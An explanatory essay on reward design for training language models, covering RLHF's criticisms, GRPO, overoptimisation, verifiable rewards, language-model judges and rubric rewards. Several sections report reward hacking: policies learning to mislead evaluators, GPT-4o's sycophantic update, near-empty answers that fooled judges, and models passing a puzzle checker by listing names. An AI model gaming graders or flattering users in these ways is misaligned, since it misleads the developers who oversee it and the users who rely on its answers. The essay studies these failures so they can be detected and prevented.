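# Rubric rewards and language-model judges in reinforcement learning: do the criticisms of RLHF return?

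## How rewards train language models, and what RLHF was criticised for

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of a system's actions a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward actions more likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, once a model has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. The model being trained is called the policy. How developers compute the reward largely determines how the finished model behaves.

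For several years the reward came from human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, fitted to their choices, scores everything the policy (the model being trained) writes. Researchers found many problems with this method. For mathematics and programming, developers then turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. No program can check a diagnosis or an essay, so developers now use language models to score such work, often with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The reward therefore depends on a model's judgement again. Whether the criticisms of RLHF also apply here depends on what they claimed and on how a reward changes a policy.

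### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes one or more answers, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its own probabilities. A grader gives each answer a numerical reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT in these terms, and adds that the reward combines several signals whose relative weights shape the result. The update uses only the numerical reward, not the reasons an answer scored well.

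A raw score is hard to use by itself, since 0.7 may be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares the policy's answers with one another. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt (DeepSeek used 64), scores them all, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

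$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group. Every token in the answer receives that same advantage. The update raises the tokens' probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative, and the push is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a fixed ratio in one step.

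Three small groups show what the division by the standard deviation does:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.805 | 0.0087 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the first group the grader sees real differences, and the best answer gets an advantage of 1.34. In the second the grader finds four nearly equal answers, one of them ahead by 0.02, and that answer gets 1.73. The third group is what a program produces when one answer in four is correct. Its advantages match the second group's exactly, because the formula cancels any constant added to the rewards and any positive factor that multiplies them. So a grader that gives 0.02 extra for a polite closing sentence moves the policy as hard as a checker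 that has found the only right answer. (These figures use the population standard deviation. With the sample version 1.73 becomes 1.5 and 1.34 becomes 1.16, and the point stands.)

How much harm this does depends on whether the error is random or consistent. If the 0.02 is random, it favours a different sort of answer each time, so its effects mostly cancel over thousands of prompts, but the effects add up if the grader consistently scores answers with polite closings too high.

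*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes this bias towards prompts where scores barely vary and reports a 2025 proposal to drop the division. Dropping it would also reduce the weight given to a rare success on a hard problem, which may be just what the policy should learn from. When one answer in 64 is correct, that answer's advantage is 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it.

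### From human choices to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy.

In the usual version of the first step, a person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Each record is called a preference label. Developers like comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better answer than to score answers consistently.

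The reward model is then a language model altered to output a single number $r$. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects two numbers with one choice, and they usually take it from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people choose each half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of $A$ predicts that they choose $A$ 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over all the pairs. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. The reward model is trained to predict which response a rater would pick, so correctness affects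 the reward only as far as it affected raters' choices.

In the third step the policy goes through the training loop with the reward model as its grader, and developers normally subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the quantity to maximise is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the size of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. A divergence of 10 means that the answers the policy now writes have become, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable as they were at the start. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting model's, and its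 scores mean less the further the policy strays. Casper and colleagues report that without it, language models often end up producing nonsensical text. GRPO keeps the penalty but places it directly in the training objective, outside the reward. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.04.

RLVR seemed to remove the learned reward altogether. For a problem with a known result, the reward is 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to that result and 0 if it is not. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward this way and uses it directly in GRPO. For programming problems, the reward depends on passing tests instead. Nobody compares two answers, no trained model computes the reward, and a fluent but wrong solution earns nothing. The break with earlier methods was less sharp than the names suggest, because DeepSeekMath ran GRPO with a trained reward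 model whose training labels came from checking answers by rule.

### Four criticisms

The case against RLHF consists of four claims, any of which could hold without the others:

1. The learned reward fails under optimisation. Past some point, further training raises the score and lowers the quality.
2. It rewards what looks good. An error that raters miss costs the policy nothing, and hiding errors pays.
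3. Its evaluators' competence limits it. Where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, their choices cannot teach the difference.
4. It carries particular raters' tastes, and spreads them to everyone who uses the model.

Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and concerns models far weaker than today's. It shows what critics had established by the time developers began looking for other rewards.

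### Overoptimisation

The reward that training raises is always a proxy for something else, such as usefulness or truth. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. It is older than RLHF and can happen without a learned reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier cases, including a summariser that learned to write barely readable text when trained on ROUGE, a simple count of word overlap with a reference summary. Casper and colleagues even list as an advantage of RLHF that it can reduce hacking compared with hand-written rewards.

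*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true one. To observe that regime, an experimenter needs the true reward at every stage of training, and human raters are too expensive to supply it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, without using those scores in training.

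The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, flattened and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to each proxy ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, and setting it to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The curve returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. If the formula held that far, a policy trained to that point would be no better than the one it started as, and its proxy score would never have looked better.

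A larger proxy left $\alpha$ almost unchanged and shrank $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater distance, but still fell afterwards. More labels also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would have done, and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. Periodically fitting a new reward model to fresh labels looks more promising in theory, because $k$ rounds add a term $\beta d \log k$ to the formula. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

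Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring length highly well beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but true quality keeps rising. If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of every apparent gain is real.

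One riddle from their appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the process. The method was simpler than reinforcement learning: sample several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With 10 samples, the chosen answer was "A sponge". With 100, it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages. But the gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and it was mistaken in rating the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

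*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the true score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall of the true score than for the formula's logarithm.

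### Rewarding what looks good

Overoptimisation would occur even if the raters were never wrong, because the problem lies in the model fitted to their choices. The second criticism concerns the choices themselves. People approve of what seems good to them, and Casper and colleagues argue that a policy trained on approval can gain it by seeming good without being good. It can do this by sounding confident or through sycophancy, which means telling people what they already believe or would like to hear. Casper and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ethan Perez and others in which larger models were more sycophantic, and RLHF did not remove the sycophancy and in some cases increased it. Models trained only to predict text were sycophantic too, and Casper and colleagues leave open how much of the problem RLHF causes.

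Wen and colleagues tested the criticism on people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with checkable answers: two-choice questions about long stories, and programming problems with a full set of tests. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments on that task and the other to general chatbot preferences. Then 35 readers and 10 programming students judged whether outputs were correct, without being told which came from before training and which from after. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

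Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the stories and by 14.3 on the programs, but correctness barely changed. On the stories, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and people accepted their wrong answers far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

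The result on story questions has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found in the code that the reward models never received the story. The policy received only the opening, cut so short that they estimate 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. Because the policy could not find most answers and the reward models could not check them, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. They reran the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, used a newer base model and asked for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts, the policy learned little beyond guessing. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model and prompt evidently mattered too.

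The first author of the original study replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. They reran one of the three settings, did not repeat the human study, and do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study still supports the claim that training improves persuasion when the grader cannot see what makes an answer right, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

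The programming half is more reliable, although the policy's input was cut short in about a third of the problems and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. It is also unusual in using no reward model. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human labels, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, which imitates how their students checked code. The checking was therefore done by a program, as in RLVR. The policy learned to write tangled programs that passed the tests people thought of and failed others. This suggests that a weak enough check rewards programs for appearing correct, even when no part of the check is learned.

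The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw on April 28. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it relied on the evaluations and the user trial. In its first, shorter statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too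 much on short-term feedback".

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and no experiment separated the several possible causes. It also concerns users' ratings, which differ from the comparisons that instructed, paid raters make. The account still strongly suggests that rewarding the model for users' approval made it worse for them. But it is also evidence that rewards can limit the problem, because the company says a different reward had kept the behaviour down until then.

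### The limits of the evaluators

Raters can make errors that the policy did not cause. Casper and colleagues cite a study of machine-written summaries in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors, and another in which people overlooked security holes in code that a model had helped to write. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens. They misjudged 41 to 43% of the story answers before any reinforcement learning, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

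Defenders of RLHF usually point out that judging is easier than doing. A reader can recognise a good proof without being able to find it, so feedback can train a policy to outperform its raters. The policy is still limited by what people can judge. Casper and colleagues expect this limit to matter most for systems that outperform humans, whose errors people would miss in ways that are hard to model or correct for.

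They also divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Mistakes from haste or boredom are tractable. The problems they class as fundamental include people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks, people's tendency to be misled, and the hacking of imperfect rewards. They concede that the boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. Better pay and longer deadlines would therefore reduce careless labelling but would not help people evaluate tasks that are too difficult for them.

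### Whose preferences

Even careful, competent raters disagree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three early RLHF projects, counting agreement among raters and between raters and researchers. The standard method treats disagreement as noise around one correct answer, but much of it may reflect genuine differences of opinion.

Comparisons also discard how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from the same survey, option $A$ is always worth 1 to an evaluator, while option $B$ is worth 10 in 40% of cases and seems worthless in the other 60%. $B$ is worth 4 on average, but $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives $A$ a reward 0.41 higher. Likewise, if 60% of raters mildly prefer a brief answer and 40% badly need a detailed one, training pushes the policy towards brief answers for everyone.

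It therefore matters who the raters are. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old, while 68% of the evaluators Anthropic hired were white. OpenAI had also selected raters partly because their judgements agreed with its researchers', so the reward may have partly reflected the laboratory's own preferences. Studies at the time found that ChatGPT models were more politically slanted after RLHF, though nobody had established the cause.

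Casper and colleagues classify choosing representative raters as a tractable problem and fitting a diverse society into one reward function as a fundamental one. Even with a perfectly representative sample of raters, a laboratory would still have to average their preferences. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, writing that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

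## What makes a reward verifiable

RLVR appealed to developers partly because checking an answer such as 7 × 8 = 56 doesn't require averaging people's preferences. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report by the Allen Institute for AI on training open language models. Its method keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a deterministic function. An answer earns a reward of 10 if it passes the function's check and 0 otherwise. About half of the 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the policy's final answer and compared it with the known one. The rest were instructions with constraints on form, such as a required length, and each type of constraint had its own checking program.

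Human preferences still influenced training, but they did not decide whether an answer passed. The policy had already been trained on preference pairs, and the value model, a second network that predicts how much reward an answer will earn, worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model. The developers also tried adding a reward model's scores to the programs' verdicts, but this made the results noisier, and they advise against it.

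### Two properties under one name

The word "verifiable" suggests that a reward is both mechanical and accurate. Here, a reward is mechanical if a fixed procedure with no learned parts produces the verdict, so that the same answer always gets the same score and anyone can read the code to find out why. It is accurate if the verdict agrees with what the developer wants, so that right answers pass and wrong ones fail.

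The definition in *Tulu 3* guarantees that the reward is computed mechanically but only assumes that it is accurate. Its formula gives 10 "if correct", but the program only checks whether one piece of text matches another or meets a constraint. A reward can have either property without the other. A program that counts words is mechanical but a poor measure of quality, and an experienced examiner may nearly always be right without following a mechanical procedure.

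*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, gives the usual case for programs. They are fast, nearly free and repeatable, and because developers know what a program computes, they can work out what it will push the model towards. None of these advantages implies that the program's verdict is right. Readable code does help indirectly, because developers can look for holes in it before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by fuzzing, or feeding a checker many odd inputs to see which wrong ones pass.

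An inaccurate check is hard to notice once training has started. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run may not show whether answers were correct, since a wrong answer that passes the check receives the same reward as a right one. Developers need information from outside the run, such as an audit in which someone checks a sample of answers properly.

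*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the problem by building a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly and comparing that reward with seven deliberately degraded versions. The degraded versions imitate shortcuts that practitioners take, such as checking only the outcome, tolerating errors in extracting the answer or applying outdated rules. Only one of the seven uses a language model to make the decision.

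### From proof to preference

Graders differ in how much they rely on learned judgement. Suppose a policy has to answer this question: a child weighs 20 kg and once had an asthma attack after taking naproxen, a painkiller related to ibuprofen. The parent has ibuprofen suspension with 100 mg per 5 ml, and the usual dose is 10 mg per kilogram. How much should the parent give?

The arithmetic gives 200 mg, which is 10 ml. The right medical answer is none, because a child who reacted this way to naproxen may react the same way to ibuprofen. Seven kinds of grader could score the policy's answer, or some part of it. They run here from the least learned judgement to the most:

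| Grader | What it checks | What would settle a disagreement between two such graders |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Whether every step of a formal proof about the dose follows | Rechecking the disputed step |
| Unit tests | Whether a dose calculator written by the policy returns the expected values | Running the calculator on the disputed input and consulting its specification |
| String match | Whether the final answer is the same text as the reference answer | Comparing the texts under one stated rule |
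| Judge with a reference answer | Whether the answer means the same as the reference | Deciding whether the two are equivalent, which a pharmacist usually can |
| Judge with a rubric | Whether the answer meets each listed criterion | Rereading the answer for that criterion, or asking the rubric's writer about the weights |
| Judge with no guide | Whether the answer is good, going by what the judge learned in training | Medical evidence or expert opinion |
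| Reward model | How highly raters would rate the answer | Asking raters again, which shows only what they prefer |

Proof assistants, unit tests and string matches are mechanical, and inspection settles any dispute about their results, but each can reward the dangerous answer. Somebody has to write the formal statement that a proof assistant checks. If that statement includes weight and concentration but omits naproxen, the policy can earn full reward for a flawless proof that the dose is 10 ml. A string match also rewards that answer if the reference answer is "10 ml". If the reference is "none", the string match rejects the correct answer "do not give ibuprofen".

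Unit tests have other gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that a checker that runs only the visible tests, or treats printed output as evidence of success, can reward code that does not do the job. In the example, a calculator that returned 10 ml for every child would pass any tests that used only children weighing 20 kg.

A language-model judge can recognise that "none" and "do not give ibuprofen" agree, but people can't settle a dispute about its verdict by reading its code. Somebody has to decide what the answer means. If there is a reference answer or a factual criterion, people can usually settle that by checking something other than another grader's opinion, but they have nothing like this to check a reward model's score against. If two reward models score the same answer 1.7 and 2.3, the scores don't contradict each other, because only differences between rewards from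 the same model carry meaning.

The table is therefore not ordered by accuracy. On this question, a competent judge with a good rubric would probably do better than any of the programs. Learned judgement also doesn't always reflect someone's preferences. DeepSeekMath's reward model was fallible, but it was trained on a rule's outputs rather than on human preferences.

### Three criteria that look alike

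A rubric for the ibuprofen question might require the answer to be exactly 350 words long, name the contraindication (the reason not to give the drug) and explain it clearly. Each criterion gets a yes or a no, so all three look equally easy to check.

A program can check whether an answer has 350 words. Programs may differ in counting "well-known" as one word or two, but a written rule settles that. However, a policy can reach 350 words by padding the answer or cutting a warning. *Tulu 3* reports overoptimised outputs on prompts with constraints of this general kind, in runs where the policy had moved far from its starting point. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), developers have dealt with such behaviour by adding a preference reward model, or a judge that checks whether the answer does what the user intended. Both additions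 reintroduce learned judgement, although avoiding it was the appeal of a verifiable reward.

Checking whether an answer names the contraindication is harder to automate. A search for "naproxen" would also pass an answer that called the earlier reaction irrelevant, so the check needs a judge that can interpret the sentence. The check can still be accurate, because if two judges disagree, a person can usually settle the disagreement by reading the answer and consulting a medical reference.

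Unlike a word count, "explains it clearly" is a criterion on which a pharmacist and a worried parent can disagree without either being wrong. A developer could measure clarity by testing whether parents act correctly after reading an answer, but not for every answer in training. The developer therefore has to ask people which explanation they find clear, or ask a model that learned from such opinions. A yes on this criterion is a preference label, even if the same checklist includes a word count.

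### Why string matching gave way to judges

Developers turned to judges for essays, but also for questions that have a definite answer. String matching fails on many of these questions because people can write the same answer in many ways. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems from four mathematical datasets. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers passed were correct, but the checkers passed only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They typically failed to match equivalent answers such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solved problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

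Under GRPO, if two answers in a group are correct and the checker wrongly rejects one, the update makes that answer less likely. If the checker rejects both and the rest of the group also fails, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a large collection of exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. For questions across many college subjects, the share was 45.4%. They replaced the rule with a language model that is given the question, the last line of the policy's solution and the reference answer, and outputs only whether the two answers match. The reward is 1 or 0, or in a "soft" version it follows the judge's confidence. In the soft version, a yes with probability 0.7 gives a reward of 0.7, and a no with probability 0.9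 gives 0.1.

Running a large judge on every answer takes a lot of compute, and policies trained with an ordinary small judge performed worse. Su and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, judge 160,000 answers that a policy had written during training, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the verdicts. No person rated any of these answers, although experts had written the reference answers for the college questions.

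With one training algorithm, policies trained on the small judge's verdicts scored 63.0% on mathematics and 28.1% on the college subjects, while those trained on the rule scored 58.5% and 26.3%. Soft rewards raised the college result to 30.0%. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the judge-trained policy's score on the college subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while the rule-trained policy's score fell from 26.2% to 16.9%.

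This advantage may be overstated for two reasons. First, the rule required the policy's answer to contain the reference answer, and reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, so the rule was a weak baseline. Second, the final results were graded by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that had taught the small judge. Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's and found a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (this measure of agreement corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree). That makes gross errors on ordinary answers unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about answers from a policy trained to satisfy a judge that learned from the grader.

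Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built a smaller judge of 1.5 billion parameters for questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other fields. It receives the question, the reference answer and a short answer extracted from the policy's response, writes out its reasoning and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. In their examples, a rule-based check rejected "4.9 N·m" because the reference answer was "4.9 J", although a newton metre of work is a joule. It also rejected a pressure of 26.32 torr because the reference answer was rounded to 26.3.

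Their main comparison used 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct. The rule accepted 22.2% of them and the new judge 78.7%. The judge had an advantage because it was trained on Gemini's annotations. More importantly, the test included only answers marked correct, so it could not show how often the judge accepts wrong ones, and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The rule's figure may also be unusually low, since Huang and colleagues found that essentially the same checker recognised 47% of correct answers on questions from this dataset.

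The effect on training was smaller than one might expect from these percentages. After 120 steps from the same starting model, the policy trained with the judge scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the policy trained with the rule scored 58.1%. On mathematics, the judge-trained policy scored 50.4% and the rule-trained policy scored 50.0%.

A verifier can also combine a program with a judge. Huang and colleagues used a judge only to recheck answers that the program had rejected. More than 98% of the answers this hybrid accepted were correct. A policy trained with it averaged 57.3% on six mathematical tests, against 55.0% with the program alone, and the advantage on general science questions was 3.6 points. Together, the three studies give good evidence that rejecting correct answers holds training back and that a judge can recover some of those answers. Huang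 and colleagues also found that the policy could earn reward for wrong answers from some judges.

### Near-empty answers that passed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially crude form of this error, discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that might introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

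They then tested a range of judges on ten inputs with no content, some of them stray punctuation and others stock openings, using questions from five datasets. Every acceptance was an error. The table gives each judge's average error rate over all inputs and datasets, and the rate for its worst combination of the two:

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
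| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Judge from *General-Reasoner* | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Judge of Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Retrained judge (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Agreement with human markers on ordinary answers, the usual way to validate a judge, did not predict these failures. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached a kappa of 0.88 with human markers on 500 normal answers, yet accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. The rates also varied sharply by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on the college exam questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics.

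The figures for the *General-Reasoner* judge overstate the danger in its original setting. Ma and colleagues' training system gives −0.5 to any response from which it cannot extract a final answer, so most of these inputs would have failed before they reached the judge. A simple program that checks responses before the judge does can remove this particular weakness.

Zhao and colleagues trained the judge itself to reject empty answers. To the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had collected, they added 20,000 examples, made by having GPT-4o-mini write solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each and labelling it as wrong. None of the test inputs appeared among the additions. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge rejected almost all of the empty answers. Its kappa with human markers was 0.90, against 0.91 for the judge of Su and colleagues, so it had not simply become stricter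 with all answers. Most of the drop in the share of empty answers accepted, from 12.6% for the untrained 7B model to 1.1%, had already come from the original 160,000 verdicts.

Other remedies gave mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average error to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, worked far better in mathematics. It cut the 72B model's error on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question tends to check whether the reference answer fits it and neglects the response, though the experiment does not establish this. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, the error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

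These models are from 2024 and 2025, and developers can now train against the whole family of inputs. The retrained judge resists empty answers similar to those it was trained on, but the results don't show how it would perform against a policy free to search for other answers that fool it.

### A wrong reward without a judge

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a comparable failure where a program did all the checking. Each of their logic puzzles describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a short rule that explains the difference. If a train with a red car goes east and a train with a blue car goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with red cars go east.

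The usual checker applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every direction comes out right. It also accepts the answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only repeats the data. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues wrote a second check that renames all the trains and cars, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and applies the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the usual check and failed the second.

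Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. GPT-5-nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Nearly all the shortcuts came on the harder half of the puzzles. Some answers worded the list to look like a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on for each eastbound train. The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts.

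This comparison is weaker than it looks. The classification of OpenAI's models is presumed, because OpenAI has not described their training in enough detail to confirm it. GPT-5-nano alone accounts for almost three-quarters of all the shortcuts. Two of the three OLMo models, whose developers publish their methods and did use RLVR, took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo 3.1, had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts, which fits the hypothesis, but the number is small.

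A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. Under the usual checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that the reward kept rising while the score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment shows that a mechanical reward can train a policy to stop doing the task, but one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle cannot show how common the problem is.

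The repair was also mechanical, so an inaccurate check does not always require a judge, although someone had to notice the shortcut and think of a test for it. An answer that only lists the examples can still pass the renaming test if it describes each eastbound train by its full set of colours and other attributes instead of by name.

Researchers disagree about how much training magnifies errors like these, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates checking errors, up to a rate of 20% in one result, and any hacking comes from the initial model. In the other, training amplifies small flaws until progress stalls or the policy collapses. The accounts conflict less if consistent errors cause most of the harm, since random errors largely cancel out. The usual train checker passed every correct list of names, and Zhao and colleagues' judge kept accepting the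 same sort of opening phrase, so in both cases the policy had a consistent error to learn.

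## Rubric rewards: scoring an answer against a checklist

Unlike the train puzzles and mathematics problems, most questions that people ask a chatbot give a grader nothing definite to compare an answer with. Two good replies to the parent with the ibuprofen might have almost no sentences in common, and a reference answer helps the judge only if it is clear which parts of it matter. A rubric lists those parts. It breaks the question of whether an answer is good into smaller yes-or-no questions, and the reward depends on which of them get a yes.

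### From written principles to checklists

Rubric rewards grew out of attempts to replace human raters with written rules. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compared pairs of answers using short principles, such as choosing the less harmful one. Its choices replaced human preference labels about harmlessness, and a reward model learned from them in the usual way. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards* (2024) came closer to a rubric. It described the right way to refuse a dangerous request using short true-or-false statements about the answer, such as "it contains an apology" or "it passes judgement on the user". A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of the results to the score from an ordinary reward model.

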